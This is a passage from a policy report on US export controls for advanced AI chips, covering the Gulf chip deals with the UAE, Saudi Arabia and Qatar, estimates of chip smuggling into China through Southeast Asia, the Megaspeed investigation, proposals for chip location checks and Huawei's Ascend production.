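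G42 and Core42 have until April 2027 to "become U.S. companies", or they will have to apply again to stay on the list. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the rule does not define the phrase. US authorities would gain far more power over G42 if it means American ownership and management, but little would change in Abu Dhabi if registering a company in Delaware is enough. The note beside the two companies' names adds to the doubt, because it says their approval expires in April 2027 unless BIS gives notice, whether or not they have become U.S. companies.

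BIS also said that it would look favourably on applications to export chips and servers involving MGX, an Emirati investment company chaired by Tahnoon, though MGX still needs a licence each time. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, objected to the favourable treatment of both companies. Freifeld quotes her as saying that the royal behind them had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. The July rule does not publish the evidence for the government's judgement that G42 is safe, so her complaint is relevant to how much weight that judgement should be given.

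### What was ready by December 2026

*UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that the first phase of the campus was complete by early December. Its two buildings have 200 megawatts of capacity, or 4% of the planned five gigawatts. Nvidia had said in October that its plans for the region were unchanged despite the conflict with Iran, according to *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict* (Combs, 2026).

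A GB300 needs roughly two kilowatts, including its share of the server, networking and cooling. The two buildings could power about 100,000 of them, though a finished building may not have its servers yet. G42's 35,000 chips would use about 70 megawatts. Importing 500,000 chips a year, as in the preliminary agreement, would require about a gigawatt of new capacity each year. American companies have other sites in the UAE, but construction on the campus had fallen far behind what would be needed for the number of chips the two governments had reportedly discussed.

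### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched Humain, the country's national AI company, in May 2025, the day before Trump arrived in Riyadh. Nvidia immediately announced that it would supply a first batch of 18,000 GB300s, with several hundred thousand chips to follow over five years. AMD, Amazon and other American companies also announced projects with Humain.

None of these announcements was a licence, and Humain had to wait until November 2025 for permission to buy up to 35,000 GB300s. The approval came during a visit to Washington by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who raised Saudi Arabia's promised investment in the United States from $600 billion to nearly $1 trillion. The same week, Humain announced plans for a 500-megawatt data centre for xAI and for up to 600,000 Nvidia chips in Saudi Arabia and the United States over three years, about 17 times as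 many as the approval covered.

Saudi Arabia did not receive the UAE's new status in July 2026, so Humain still needs licences. This lets the US government check how Humain used one shipment before approving the next, whereas G42 can keep importing until April 2027 unless BIS changes the list.

Qatar's agreement has the clearest terms. The U.S. Department of Commerce will authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, according to its *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's new name for AI.) Up to 100,000 are for Qai, the national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres that American companies operate in Qatar. The conditions cover physical access to the chips, remote access and checks on customers' identity, and BIS will monitor compliance.

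The department says these requirements are similar to those in its earlier deals in the region, but it has published only this outline. Outsiders cannot tell, for example, whether Qai may rent chips to a Singaporean company with a Chinese parent. By early December, iFynx had found no confirmed sale. It also notes that Qatar has far fewer data centres than its neighbours.

### Did the Gulf turn away from Chinese technology?

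Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact as Nvidia crisis clouds* (2026) presents closer cooperation with the UAE, Qatar and Israel as part of an American effort to reduce China's advantage in technology. Supporters of the Gulf agreements say that supplying American chips has moved the region away from Chinese suppliers.

G42 is their best example, and it did give up a lot. But Peng Xiao announced the change in December 2023, a few months after Washington began to require licences and almost two years before it approved 35,000 chips for his company. G42 responded to the restriction by removing the equipment that stood in the way of a licence, the opposite of what the vacuum argument predicts. The prospect of supply also mattered, since a company with no hope of a licence would have had no reason to give up Huawei.

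Saudi officials reacted similarly. In May 2024 the head of Alat, a state-owned electronics company, told Bloomberg that the company would withdraw from China if the United States asked. According to Bloomberg, Humain has promised not to buy Huawei equipment.

This evidence is limited as a test of American leverage because neither company was giving up a comparable supply of Chinese AI chips. G42 had begun working with OpenAI and the American chip designer Cerebras before it announced the phase-out, so it might have chosen American technology without any pressure. It might also bargain harder if Huawei could one day supply enough chips for a large data centre.

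The change was also limited to particular companies. American conditions determined what G42 and Humain could install beside their Nvidia chips, but did not stop other buyers in either country from choosing Chinese products. Emirati mobile operators had Huawei equipment in their 5G networks. Huawei opened a cloud computing centre in Riyadh in 2023, and the Saudi oil company Aramco has run a DeepSeek model in its own data centre.

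Lock-in now favours Nvidia in the largest data centres, because a buyer that has built around one supplier cannot easily leave, even when it has reason to worry about that supplier. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*, describes the region's plans as a huge bet on Nvidia and reports that turmoil at the company in November 2026 threatened to complicate them.

### Strategic computing power abroad

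Critics of the agreements object first to their size. In May 2025 Heim, who had defended the Diffusion Rule, estimated that five gigawatts could power 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, and said the campus was larger than any other AI project announced by then.

The Diffusion Rule's limits, which are set in total processing performance (TPP), give a way to measure this. Nvidia rates the GB300 at 15,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers without sparsity. Its TPP is therefore 15,000 × 4 = 60,000, about 3.8 times that of an H100.

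| Limit or approval | Number of chips | H100s with the same TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule, country allocation for 2025–2027 | Any mix | 50,000 |
| Diffusion Rule, cap for one approved company in one country in 2027 | Any mix | 320,000 |
| G42's approval of November 2025 | 35,000 GB300s | 133,000 |
| Qatar's agreement, through 2028 | 300,000, if all are GB300s | 1.1 million |
| UAE's preliminary agreement, per year | 500,000, if all are GB300s | 1.9 million |

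The comparison overstates the GB300's advantage, because training mostly uses higher-precision numbers, on which the chip is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. Even so, G42's first approval exceeded what the Diffusion Rule would have let all Emirati companies together import under ordinary licences in three years. Even as an approved data centre operator, G42 could not have had so many chips under the rule before the second quarter of 2026.

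Qatar's agreement also measures imports in chips, whereas the Diffusion Rule measured them in total processing performance (TPP). If Nvidia's 2028 model is three times as powerful as the GB300, Qatar can import three times as much computing power with each remaining chip.

American companies will operate most of the chips, which addresses part of the criticism. Their share is two thirds in Qatar and was reportedly four fifths in the UAE's preliminary agreement. An American operator has to obey US law, can refuse a customer, and can cut off access from abroad. The Diffusion Rule relied on the same safeguard, but it also had a 7% limit for each country, and the July 2026 rule has no equivalent.

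Operating the chips also does not give a company control over the site. The UAE has authority over the land and power supply in Abu Dhabi, and the campus is within range of Iranian missiles. If relations broke down, OpenAI could lock its users out of Stargate UAE but could not bring the servers home. The UAE could not easily repair or replace the chips, which would make seizing them less attractive. The United States would also lose the use of them, and this would matter more if American developers had come to depend on the campus.

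As for diversion, BIS has an export control officer in the UAE, says it works closely with the local authorities, and describes the country as a regional leader in trade controls. But Freifeld notes that the UAE is the only A:5 country outside the multilateral export control regimes, the groups in which supplier countries agree common limits. There is no public evidence that G42 has diverted chips since its agreement with Microsoft. Servers in two large buildings are also much easier to count than small orders spread among dealers.

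Renting out chips is harder to check. When BIS put G42 on the list in July 2026, US rules still did not restrict most remote access by Chinese companies, so any protection had to come from the private terms of the agreements and licences. The November 2026 rule partly filled this gap.

### The American AI Exports Program

Gulf governments can pay for their own data centres, but most countries that might choose a Chinese supplier cannot. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, directing the Commerce Department to promote complete packages of American AI technology abroad. The department launched the American AI Exports Program that October (Baker Botts, *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*). The programme's stated aims are to extend American leadership in AI and make other countries less dependent on technology from US adversaries.

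The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) invited groups of companies to apply between April and June 2026. Each group had to offer a "full-stack" package with five layers:

1. hardware and infrastructure, such as chips, servers, networking and cloud services
2. systems for preparing and labelling data
3. AI models
4. security for the models and systems
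5. applications for particular uses, such as health care, farming or government administration

An American company must lead each group. The department presumes that a package has enough American content if US manufacturing and related costs account for at least 51% of the value of the hardware. That share could be hard to reach for a package built around chips from Taiwan, but a group that falls short can still qualify. Companies from China and other "countries of concern" cannot be members or subcontractors, and packages cannot include their open models. The hardware may include Chinese products if the group discloses them, presumably because a data centre contains many ordinary parts that come from China.

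Foreign companies can join the program, and in exceptional cases a foreign company can be the main supplier of hardware or models for its own country. For example, a French developer could provide the model in a package for France. This makes the program more attractive to governments that want a domestic AI industry, a goal the Diffusion Rule did little to support.

Successful groups go on a menu that US diplomats present to foreign buyers. They may also get faster export licence reviews and priority referrals to government lenders. Applicants can ask for direct loans, loan guarantees, equity investment, political risk insurance or feasibility studies. According to Mondaq's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*, the Economic Diplomacy Action Group, an interagency committee, coordinates the support.

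The call for proposals set aside no new money. Bodies such as the Export-Import Bank and the Development Finance Corporation, the government's overseas investment agency, decide each case under their own rules, and selection for the program guarantees neither finance nor an export licence. Huawei's buyers in the 5G market had firmer financing, through a credit line from the China Development Bank.

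Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described delays and confusion in the program even before applications opened. The government received 78 applications by the deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). The government named the first 33 groups on 16 November 2026, after renaming the program the American SI Exports Program. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* (2026) reports that 19 companies lead these groups.

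The program had approved these groups as sellers without requiring them to have a buyer. A second track, for companies that already have a particular deal in view, opened for applications only on 30 November. It lets them offer just the layers the deal requires. So by late 2026 the program had chosen many sellers, but it was too early to judge whether it could win a contract that would otherwise have gone to China.

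Some packages have little to do with selling chips. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, describes Salesforce's offer of software for managing data and building AI agents, which runs on the company's cloud service on US infrastructure. A ministry that wants to automate its paperwork might choose this offer over a Chinese product, but a government that wants its own data centre would still have to compare hardware suppliers.

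Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) worry in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that officials will approve deals that companies would have pursued anyway. They want the government to use the program as economic statecraft. The call for proposals partly meets this aim by favouring markets where American support could sway a buyer choosing between American and Chinese technology, as Egypt has had to do. But officials can approve a package for any market if they think it serves the national interest, and they do not use a fixed scoring system.

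The think tank IFP wants officials to check that a project will have enough customers at its planned size. It cites a one-gigawatt data centre that Microsoft and G42 planned in Kenya, which has reportedly stalled. The case is also a reason for caution about the argument that Chinese companies will fill the vacuum if American ones do not supply a market, since they have no obvious reason to take over a project that failed for lack of customers. IFP also recommends packages with local infrastructure and privacy protection for governments that do not want their data abroad.

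### Draft rules that came to nothing

The administration tried more than once to write general rules to accompany its separate deals. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported a draft rule that would have formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule and required licences for AI chips going to Malaysia and Thailand to prevent diversion. BIS did not issue it at the time.

In March 2026, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that officials were considering a broader draft, which would have required licences for exports to nearly the whole world, with stricter conditions for larger orders. Orders of fewer than 1,000 chips would have gone through a simple process. For orders of 200,000 or more, officials were considering whether to require security guarantees from the buyer's government or investment in American AI data centres. The Commerce Department said it was discussing how to formalise the approach of its Middle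 East agreements.

This would have restored the worldwide requirement that the administration had criticised ten months earlier, but replaced fixed national caps with a system in which investment could secure more chips. It would also have given Washington bargaining power in countries such as India and Poland, where most buyers needed no licence. Customers who had complained in 2025 that they could not predict their future supply would have found planning even harder, because the outcome of an investment negotiation is less predictable than a published quota.

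The department withdrew the draft from review by other agencies later that month. On 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that the administration no longer intended to replace the Diffusion Rule and would focus on new rulemaking, according to Morgan Lewis. The UAE rule had taken effect four days earlier, and the law firm expects it to be the template for other Gulf and partner countries.

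The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) finally removed the Diffusion Rule from the regulations in November. It extended the licence requirement to Malaysia and Thailand, as the July 2025 draft proposed, and to Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, because the Bureau considered the risk of diversion higher than normal in all five countries.

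## How chips and rented computing power reached Chinese companies through Southeast Asia

Four of the five countries that BIS added to the licence requirement in November 2026 are in Southeast Asia. Until then, a buyer there with no Chinese parent could import AI chips without a US licence. Chinese companies got computing power through the region in several ways, which US law treated very differently.

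| How a Chinese company gets computing power | Where the chips are | US rules before November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Buys smuggled chips | China | Illegal |
| Buys chips through a foreign subsidiary | Outside China | Licence required since November 2023 |
| Rents chips from a company that is not Chinese | Outside China | Mostly no licence |

The published estimates of smuggling count only chips that physically entered China. They leave out everything that Chinese companies owned or rented abroad.

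### How many chips smugglers moved into China

The trade seems to have been small at first. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) guessed that hundreds of controlled AI chips, or perhaps a few thousand, would reach China that year. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a much higher range for 2024, from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000.

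The evidence was indirect. Six news organisations had reported large deals, including a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s. The researchers also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' stock figures implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

CNAS then modelled two kinds of smuggling. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers and re-export them. In the other, a cloud company buys in bulk directly from chip or server makers and passes some of the hardware on. Nobody knows how many such companies exist or how much they order, so the model draws a random value for each unknown from a plausible range, calculates a total and repeats this many times. The spread of the totals gives the range of the estimate.

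Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the largest estimate, 660,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. H100 equivalents measure computing power by a chip's speed on 8-bit numbers, and one of Nvidia's newer B200s counts as more than two.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated the trade from both ends. For the export end, it added up the publicly alleged cases, which came to about 157,000 chips or 282,000 H100 equivalents. It then lowered the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. The adjustment for undetected smuggling matters most. If 200,000 H100 equivalents from the known cases reached China, for example, the true total would be 250,000 if they were 80% of all smuggled chips, but two million if they were 10%. Epoch AI used a range of 10% to 80%, with a median of 25% based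 partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. No one can yet tell whether chip smuggling resembles either.

At the Chinese end, Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. Its ranges for 2024 were 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. The midpoints of these ranges on a logarithmic scale are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips, which gives roughly 118,000 chips in all. Epoch AI thought that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, so the total would be about 144,000. That is very close to the CNAS median, but Epoch AI took its ranges from CNAS's model, so the match does little to confirm the CNAS estimate independently.

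Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at ChinaTalk, also started from the CNAS figure to project the 2025 total. The table uses Epoch AI's conversions.

| Estimate | Period | Median, chips | Median, H100 equivalents | 90% range, H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| Zakaria | To the end of 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
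| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

Trade statistics provide a more independent check. An analysis summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Selling controlled chips is legal inside China, so a Chinese importer has less reason than a Malaysian exporter to hide a shipment from customs. At about $31,000 a chip, the average in the largest US prosecution, the $3.2 billion gap would buy roughly 100,000 chips. But two countries' trade figures can differ for legitimate reasons, such as when goods pass through a third port, and Epoch AI describes the gap only as consistent with smuggling.

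Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The share is closer to a quarter if the total is the 2.7 million H100 equivalents in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which includes an estimate for Western cloud services. Even the low end of Epoch's range, 290,000 H100 equivalents, would be substantial. If that figure is correct, investigators or journalists had already found most of the smuggled computing power.

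### The US prosecutions

In November 2026 the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said that prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations of chip smuggling since President Trump returned to office. The largest case concerns employees of Supermicro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Prosecutors accuse them of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a pass-through company identified as Company-1. According to the indictment, Company-1 could not have stored or used so many servers, and most of those it ordered at the defendants' direction went to China through a network of brokers.

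The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China, all of it in April and May 2025. Epoch AI therefore assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth reached China. The top of that range is about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100 equivalents.

The other cases are much smaller. Hao Global is believed to have got 1,776 H100s into China, according to a plea deal. The allegations against ALX Solutions involve about 1,600 H100s, and the allegations in the Janford Realtor case involve 400 A100s. Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that most of the allegations on its list had not yet been proved in court.

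Supermicro and the Singapore company Megaspeed together account for nearly 90% of the alleged total in H100 equivalents. The export half of the estimate therefore depends heavily on how those two cases turn out, and the evidence about Megaspeed is considerably weaker than the evidence about Supermicro.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a cloud company that started in 2023 and had data centres in Malaysia. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, and that Nvidia had catalogued equipment containing about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI listed the 50,000-chip difference as a possible diversion. But the missing chips could have been in a warehouse or in transit, and Epoch AI's model allows that none of them went to China.

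The Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents inspected the company that month and interviewed its chief executive at the time, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

Singapore began its own investigation in February 2025, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). Companies had bought servers and shipped them through Singapore to Malaysia, and police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone somewhere else, contrary to the buyers' declarations. They needed records from abroad, particularly from Supermicro, which gave only limited cooperation. Singapore asked the US authorities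 for help in July 2025 and several times after September, and says it has received little.

In February 2026 the police concluded that they lacked enough evidence to show that Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for knowingly playing down her role in the company, and barred her from returning to Singapore. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues. The company told reporters that it ran a "legitimate and lawful business", according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

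On 23 November 2026 BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List, its list of foreign companies that need a licence for controlled American goods. For these seven, the requirement covers everything subject to the US export regulations, and BIS will deny applications by default. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) reports that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not find that any had happened. It also found no reports of criminal charges against Megaspeed. AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) goes further than the BIS finding, saying US authorities allege that Megaspeed diverted chips to China. Another of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is reportedly a subsidiary of Alibaba, which said that Apex had never diverted restricted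 chips.

Democrats on two House committees have asked the Commerce Department whether Nvidia contacted the investigators and whether anyone halted the inquiry, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The two departments' statement did not accuse Nvidia or officials of wrongdoing.

### Chinese subsidiaries abroad and the guidance of May 2026

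Many exporters appear to have lost sight of the licence requirement for Chinese subsidiaries in 2025, because of where it stood in the regulations.

BIS originally put the provision on Chinese parent companies among the controls on particular end users. In January 2025 the Diffusion Rule moved it, for the most strictly controlled chips, into the section with the new worldwide licence requirement. Four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule's new requirements. A reader could easily conclude that BIS had stopped enforcing the whole section, including the older provision on Chinese parents. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits*, a law firm's note to clients, refers to industry-wide confusion that could have led companies to break the rules by accident.

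In guidance issued on 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security clarified that its promise not to enforce the worldwide requirement had never applied to buyers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. An exporter to Malaysia therefore has to find out who ultimately owns the customer, even if the customer is registered in Malaysia and has an address there.

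BIS allowed "bona fide" data centre operators to go on using, storing and servicing the chips they already had until further notice, provided they otherwise complied with the regulations. It did not say whether a Chinese subsidiary that had bought its chips without a licence could count as bona fide. It also reminded companies how to report their own violations, which Greenberg Traurig took as a possible sign of stricter enforcement.

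The number of chips involved is very uncertain. Tolomia (2026), in *The U.S. is closing a loophole*, cites a Reuters report in which one unnamed person in the chip supply chain put it in the hundreds of thousands but gave no method. If that is right, purchases by subsidiaries in a single year were on the same scale as all the smuggling up to then. Nvidia told Reuters that the guidance changed nothing for it, because the Commerce Department had already informed it of the requirement by letter. Server makers and distributors may have understood the requirement differently.

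The requirement applies to exports, so it also does not cover a sale to a Chinese company's American subsidiary for use in an American data centre. EconoTimes reports that senators asked the Commerce Department in a letter of 12 November 2026 to address such subsidiaries, along with smuggling and remote access.

### The suspended rule on affiliates

In a September 2025 rule, BIS also tried to extend Entity List restrictions automatically from listed companies to any company at least 50% owned by one or more of them. BIS would add up their stakes, including indirect ones, so the rule would cover a Singapore firm in which three listed companies each owned 20%.

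The rule was in force for about six weeks. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended it from 10 November 2025 and set it to return automatically a year later. Shortly before the rule was due to return, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension until 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the trade truce between the two countries.

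The suspension of the affiliates rule has a limited effect on AI chips, because a subsidiary of a listed Chinese company already needs a licence for them on account of its Chinese ultimate parent. The rule would add companies with several listed shareholders and no single Chinese parent, and it would cover other American goods, such as ordinary server parts. It would also cover subsidiaries of listed companies that are not Chinese. In November 2026 BIS had to name Megaspeed's Singapore and Thai companies separately, and if Megaspeed's owners set up another subsidiary, BIS will have to find and list that one too.

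### Rented computing power

Before November 2026, a Chinese company could generally rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia if it was not under sanctions and did not use them for a prohibited purpose, such as weapons development. The scale of these rentals is hard to estimate because they were lawful, so there are no prosecutions to draw on, and cloud companies rarely publish customer lists.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, an analysis that draws on Epoch AI's sales data, estimates that about nine million of the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents sold worldwide between 2022 and 2025 were commercially available to rent. That capacity was available to customers worldwide, but if Chinese companies rented just 7% of it, they would have had as much computing power as all the smuggled chips in Epoch AI's median estimate provided.

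Renting is also less risky than buying smuggled chips. A smuggled chip can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI, and comes without the maker's normal support. A rented chip is in a professionally run data centre, and the Chinese customer can return it when a better model appears. But the owner can end the contract, and the US government can order it to, as BIS began to do in November 2026 by requiring licences for large-scale rentals.

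### Enforcement in Singapore, Malaysia and Washington

Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. Its prosecutors can act only if someone has broken Singapore law, usually by lying to a supplier about where the servers will end up. Between February 2025 and July 2026, they charged four people and four companies with fraud by false representation and other offences, which carry sentences of up to 20 years. Three of the four people were probably the men police arrested in early 2025 over servers worth $390 million.

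This approach reaches buyers who lie to their suppliers, but a company that told its supplier the truth and then shipped AI chips to China would not have committed this kind of fraud. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said after the Megaspeed listing that Singapore did not want companies to use it as a "conduit" to get around American controls. The Ministry of Home Affairs says it expects companies to take such controls into account.

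In July 2025, the same month that a draft US rule for Malaysia and Thailand was reported, Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone exporting or transshipping high-performance AI chips of American origin would need a permit under the country's Strategic Trade Act. The requirement gives Malaysian customs legal grounds to stop a shipment to China that lacks a permit. It does not stop Chinese customers from renting chips that stay in Malaysia, and smugglers who already make false declarations are unlikely to apply for permits. Epoch AI's trade comparison combines 2024 and 2025, so it cannot show whether the requirement had any effect.

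BIS has few resources for this work. Its 2025 budget was $191 million, and enforcement funding had fallen in real terms even as the bureau took on the controls against Russia and the new ones on chips. CNAS compared an enforcement budget of about $55 million with the roughly $140 million that smugglers probably made from just three reported deals. The White House asked for $313 million for 2026, and CNAS argued that the increase would pay for itself through fines. The Commerce and Justice Departments say that penalties in export control cases have risen eighteenfold compared with the Biden administration, but that figure covers all kinds of goods, not just chips.

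The Megaspeed case also suggests that there are problems besides money. Singapore's police had been investigating the company for four months when they learned, on the day of the BIS inspection, that the Americans were interested in it too. The Entity List decision came 17 months after the inspection. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed by then, but a private "no sell" list does not bind other suppliers.

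### Checking where a chip is

An inspector can visit only a few data centres a year, so several proposals would shift more of the checking to sellers or to the chips themselves. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* recommends that the government certify distributors, require approved shipping companies and digitise shipping documents. CNAS wants sellers to notify BIS of every export and change of ownership. It also wants rewards for whistleblowers and software that lets owners prove a chip is not in China.

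The software would use the timing method that BIS suggested in the Diffusion Rule. The chip would sign its reply with a key stored only on the chip, so a smuggler could not fake the reply without that key. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives ten milliseconds after the server's request has come from at most 1,500 kilometres away. If the server is in southern Malaysia, the chip cannot be in mainland China. A slow reply does not prove that anyone has moved the chip, because the network may be congested.

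CNAS suggested that BIS could make regular proof of location a condition of export licences. That would have had little effect in Malaysia or Singapore in 2025, because most buyers there did not need a licence. Congress could impose the requirement directly, and Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill to do this, the Chip Security Act, in May 2025. It would have the Commerce Department require a location check on controlled AI chips before export, and make exporters report chips found where they should not be.

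Nvidia objected to building government controls into chips. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that "kill switches" and backdoors would give hackers and hostile states a weakness to exploit. This is a good argument against a remote off switch but a weaker one against a location check, which doesn't have to give anyone control of the chip. Reuters reported by December that Nvidia had developed location software that customers could choose to install.

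The commercial objection is harder to answer, because buyers may distrust a chip that reports to a server under American influence, whatever the software does. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, citing American proposals to track chips. Gulf or Malaysian buyers could have similar doubts, and Huawei would have reason to encourage them.

A location check would also miss rentals, because a chip in Johor would pass even while training a model for a company in Beijing.

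### What a country-based rule would have stopped

If BIS had included Malaysia and Singapore when it extended the licence requirement to the Gulf in November 2023, every large purchase in those two countries would have needed an application naming the buyer and the intended use. Officials could then have asked a front company there with no room for the servers where it planned to put them, which would have made the scheme in the Supermicro indictment harder to carry out.

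A licence requirement might not have stopped a company like Megaspeed, which had real data centres with, by Nvidia's count, tens of thousands of chips in them. Under the 2023 rule, officials would have started from a presumption of approval for buyers with no Chinese parent. They could still have made reporting a condition of the licence, compared each new order with the chips already installed, and refused the next licence if the numbers did not match.

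A cap would have been a firmer limit. The Diffusion Rule allowed Malaysia about 50,000 H100s under ordinary licences through 2027, and the chips missing from Megaspeed's inventory alone amount to 111,000 H100 equivalents. But companies did not have to comply with the rule until 15 May 2025. By then, most of the shipments that prosecutors traced to China in the Supermicro case had already taken place, and Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed only weeks later.

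Small deals would have been harder to catch because the Diffusion Rule let each buyer import about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, enough for the quantities in the ALX and Janford cases. Such cases make up less than 1% of the alleged total, but that share may be too low. Investigators are more likely to notice big cases, and reporters who contacted sellers in China found many with only dozens or hundreds of chips to offer.

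Smugglers could also have moved their front companies to a country without the requirement, such as the Philippines. The requirement would more clearly have helped with sales to Chinese subsidiaries. Those sales already needed a licence in any country, but an exporter could overlook this by misjudging who owned the customer. If all buyers in Malaysia had needed a licence, that misjudgement would not have mattered.

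Rentals would mostly have continued. An American cloud company with a Malaysian data centre would have been a strong candidate for a licence. It could then have rented the chips to a Chinese developer, unless BIS had included a condition about customers in the licence.

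## Huawei's chips abroad: how many, how good, and who is buying

Chinese companies smuggle and rent Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia because they cannot get enough good ones at home. Yet the vacuum argument assumes that a Chinese supplier could equip other countries' data centres. That supplier would have to make enough chips that are good enough (premise 2), be willing to export them (premise 3) and keep its customers afterwards (premise 4). Huawei, the main candidate, has offered its Ascend chips to buyers in the Gulf, Southeast Asia and Egypt since 2025, but published reports describe only bids, evaluations and studies, not signed contracts.

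### How many chips Huawei makes

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House subcommittee that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year and that most or all of them would go to customers in China. He also warned against a false sense of security, because China was investing heavily and catching up quickly.

Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, four times Kessler's figure. The numbers may differ partly because Kessler was talking about production capacity, whereas Epoch AI counted finished chips, many of which contained foreign parts. When engineers took apart an Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, they found processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. According to Epoch AI, Huawei got around US controls in 2024 by buying about $500 million of TSMC wafers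 through another company.

For 2026, Epoch AI took the memory Huawei could obtain, matched each type to the chips that can use it, and added up the results. The last column uses Epoch AI's conversion rates, under which a 910C has about 0.79 of an H100's computing power and an Ascend 950 has about 0.51.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower Chinese memory | 750,000 | 379,000 |
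| Ascend 910C | Foreign memory, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips, which agrees with the total. But the two figures are not fully independent, since Epoch AI took the 750,000 in the first row from a press report of Huawei's plans. Epoch AI calls its estimate of smuggled memory highly speculative because it inferred the quantity from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue.

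Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power, and at most 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, because a hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be 88 million H100 equivalents, almost four times Nvidia's output that year.

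### The limits on production

The main limit on Huawei's production is the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies placed beside the processor so that data can move quickly between the two. Before US controls on HBM took effect around the end of 2024, Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks. A 910C needs eight stacks of 16 gigabytes each, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

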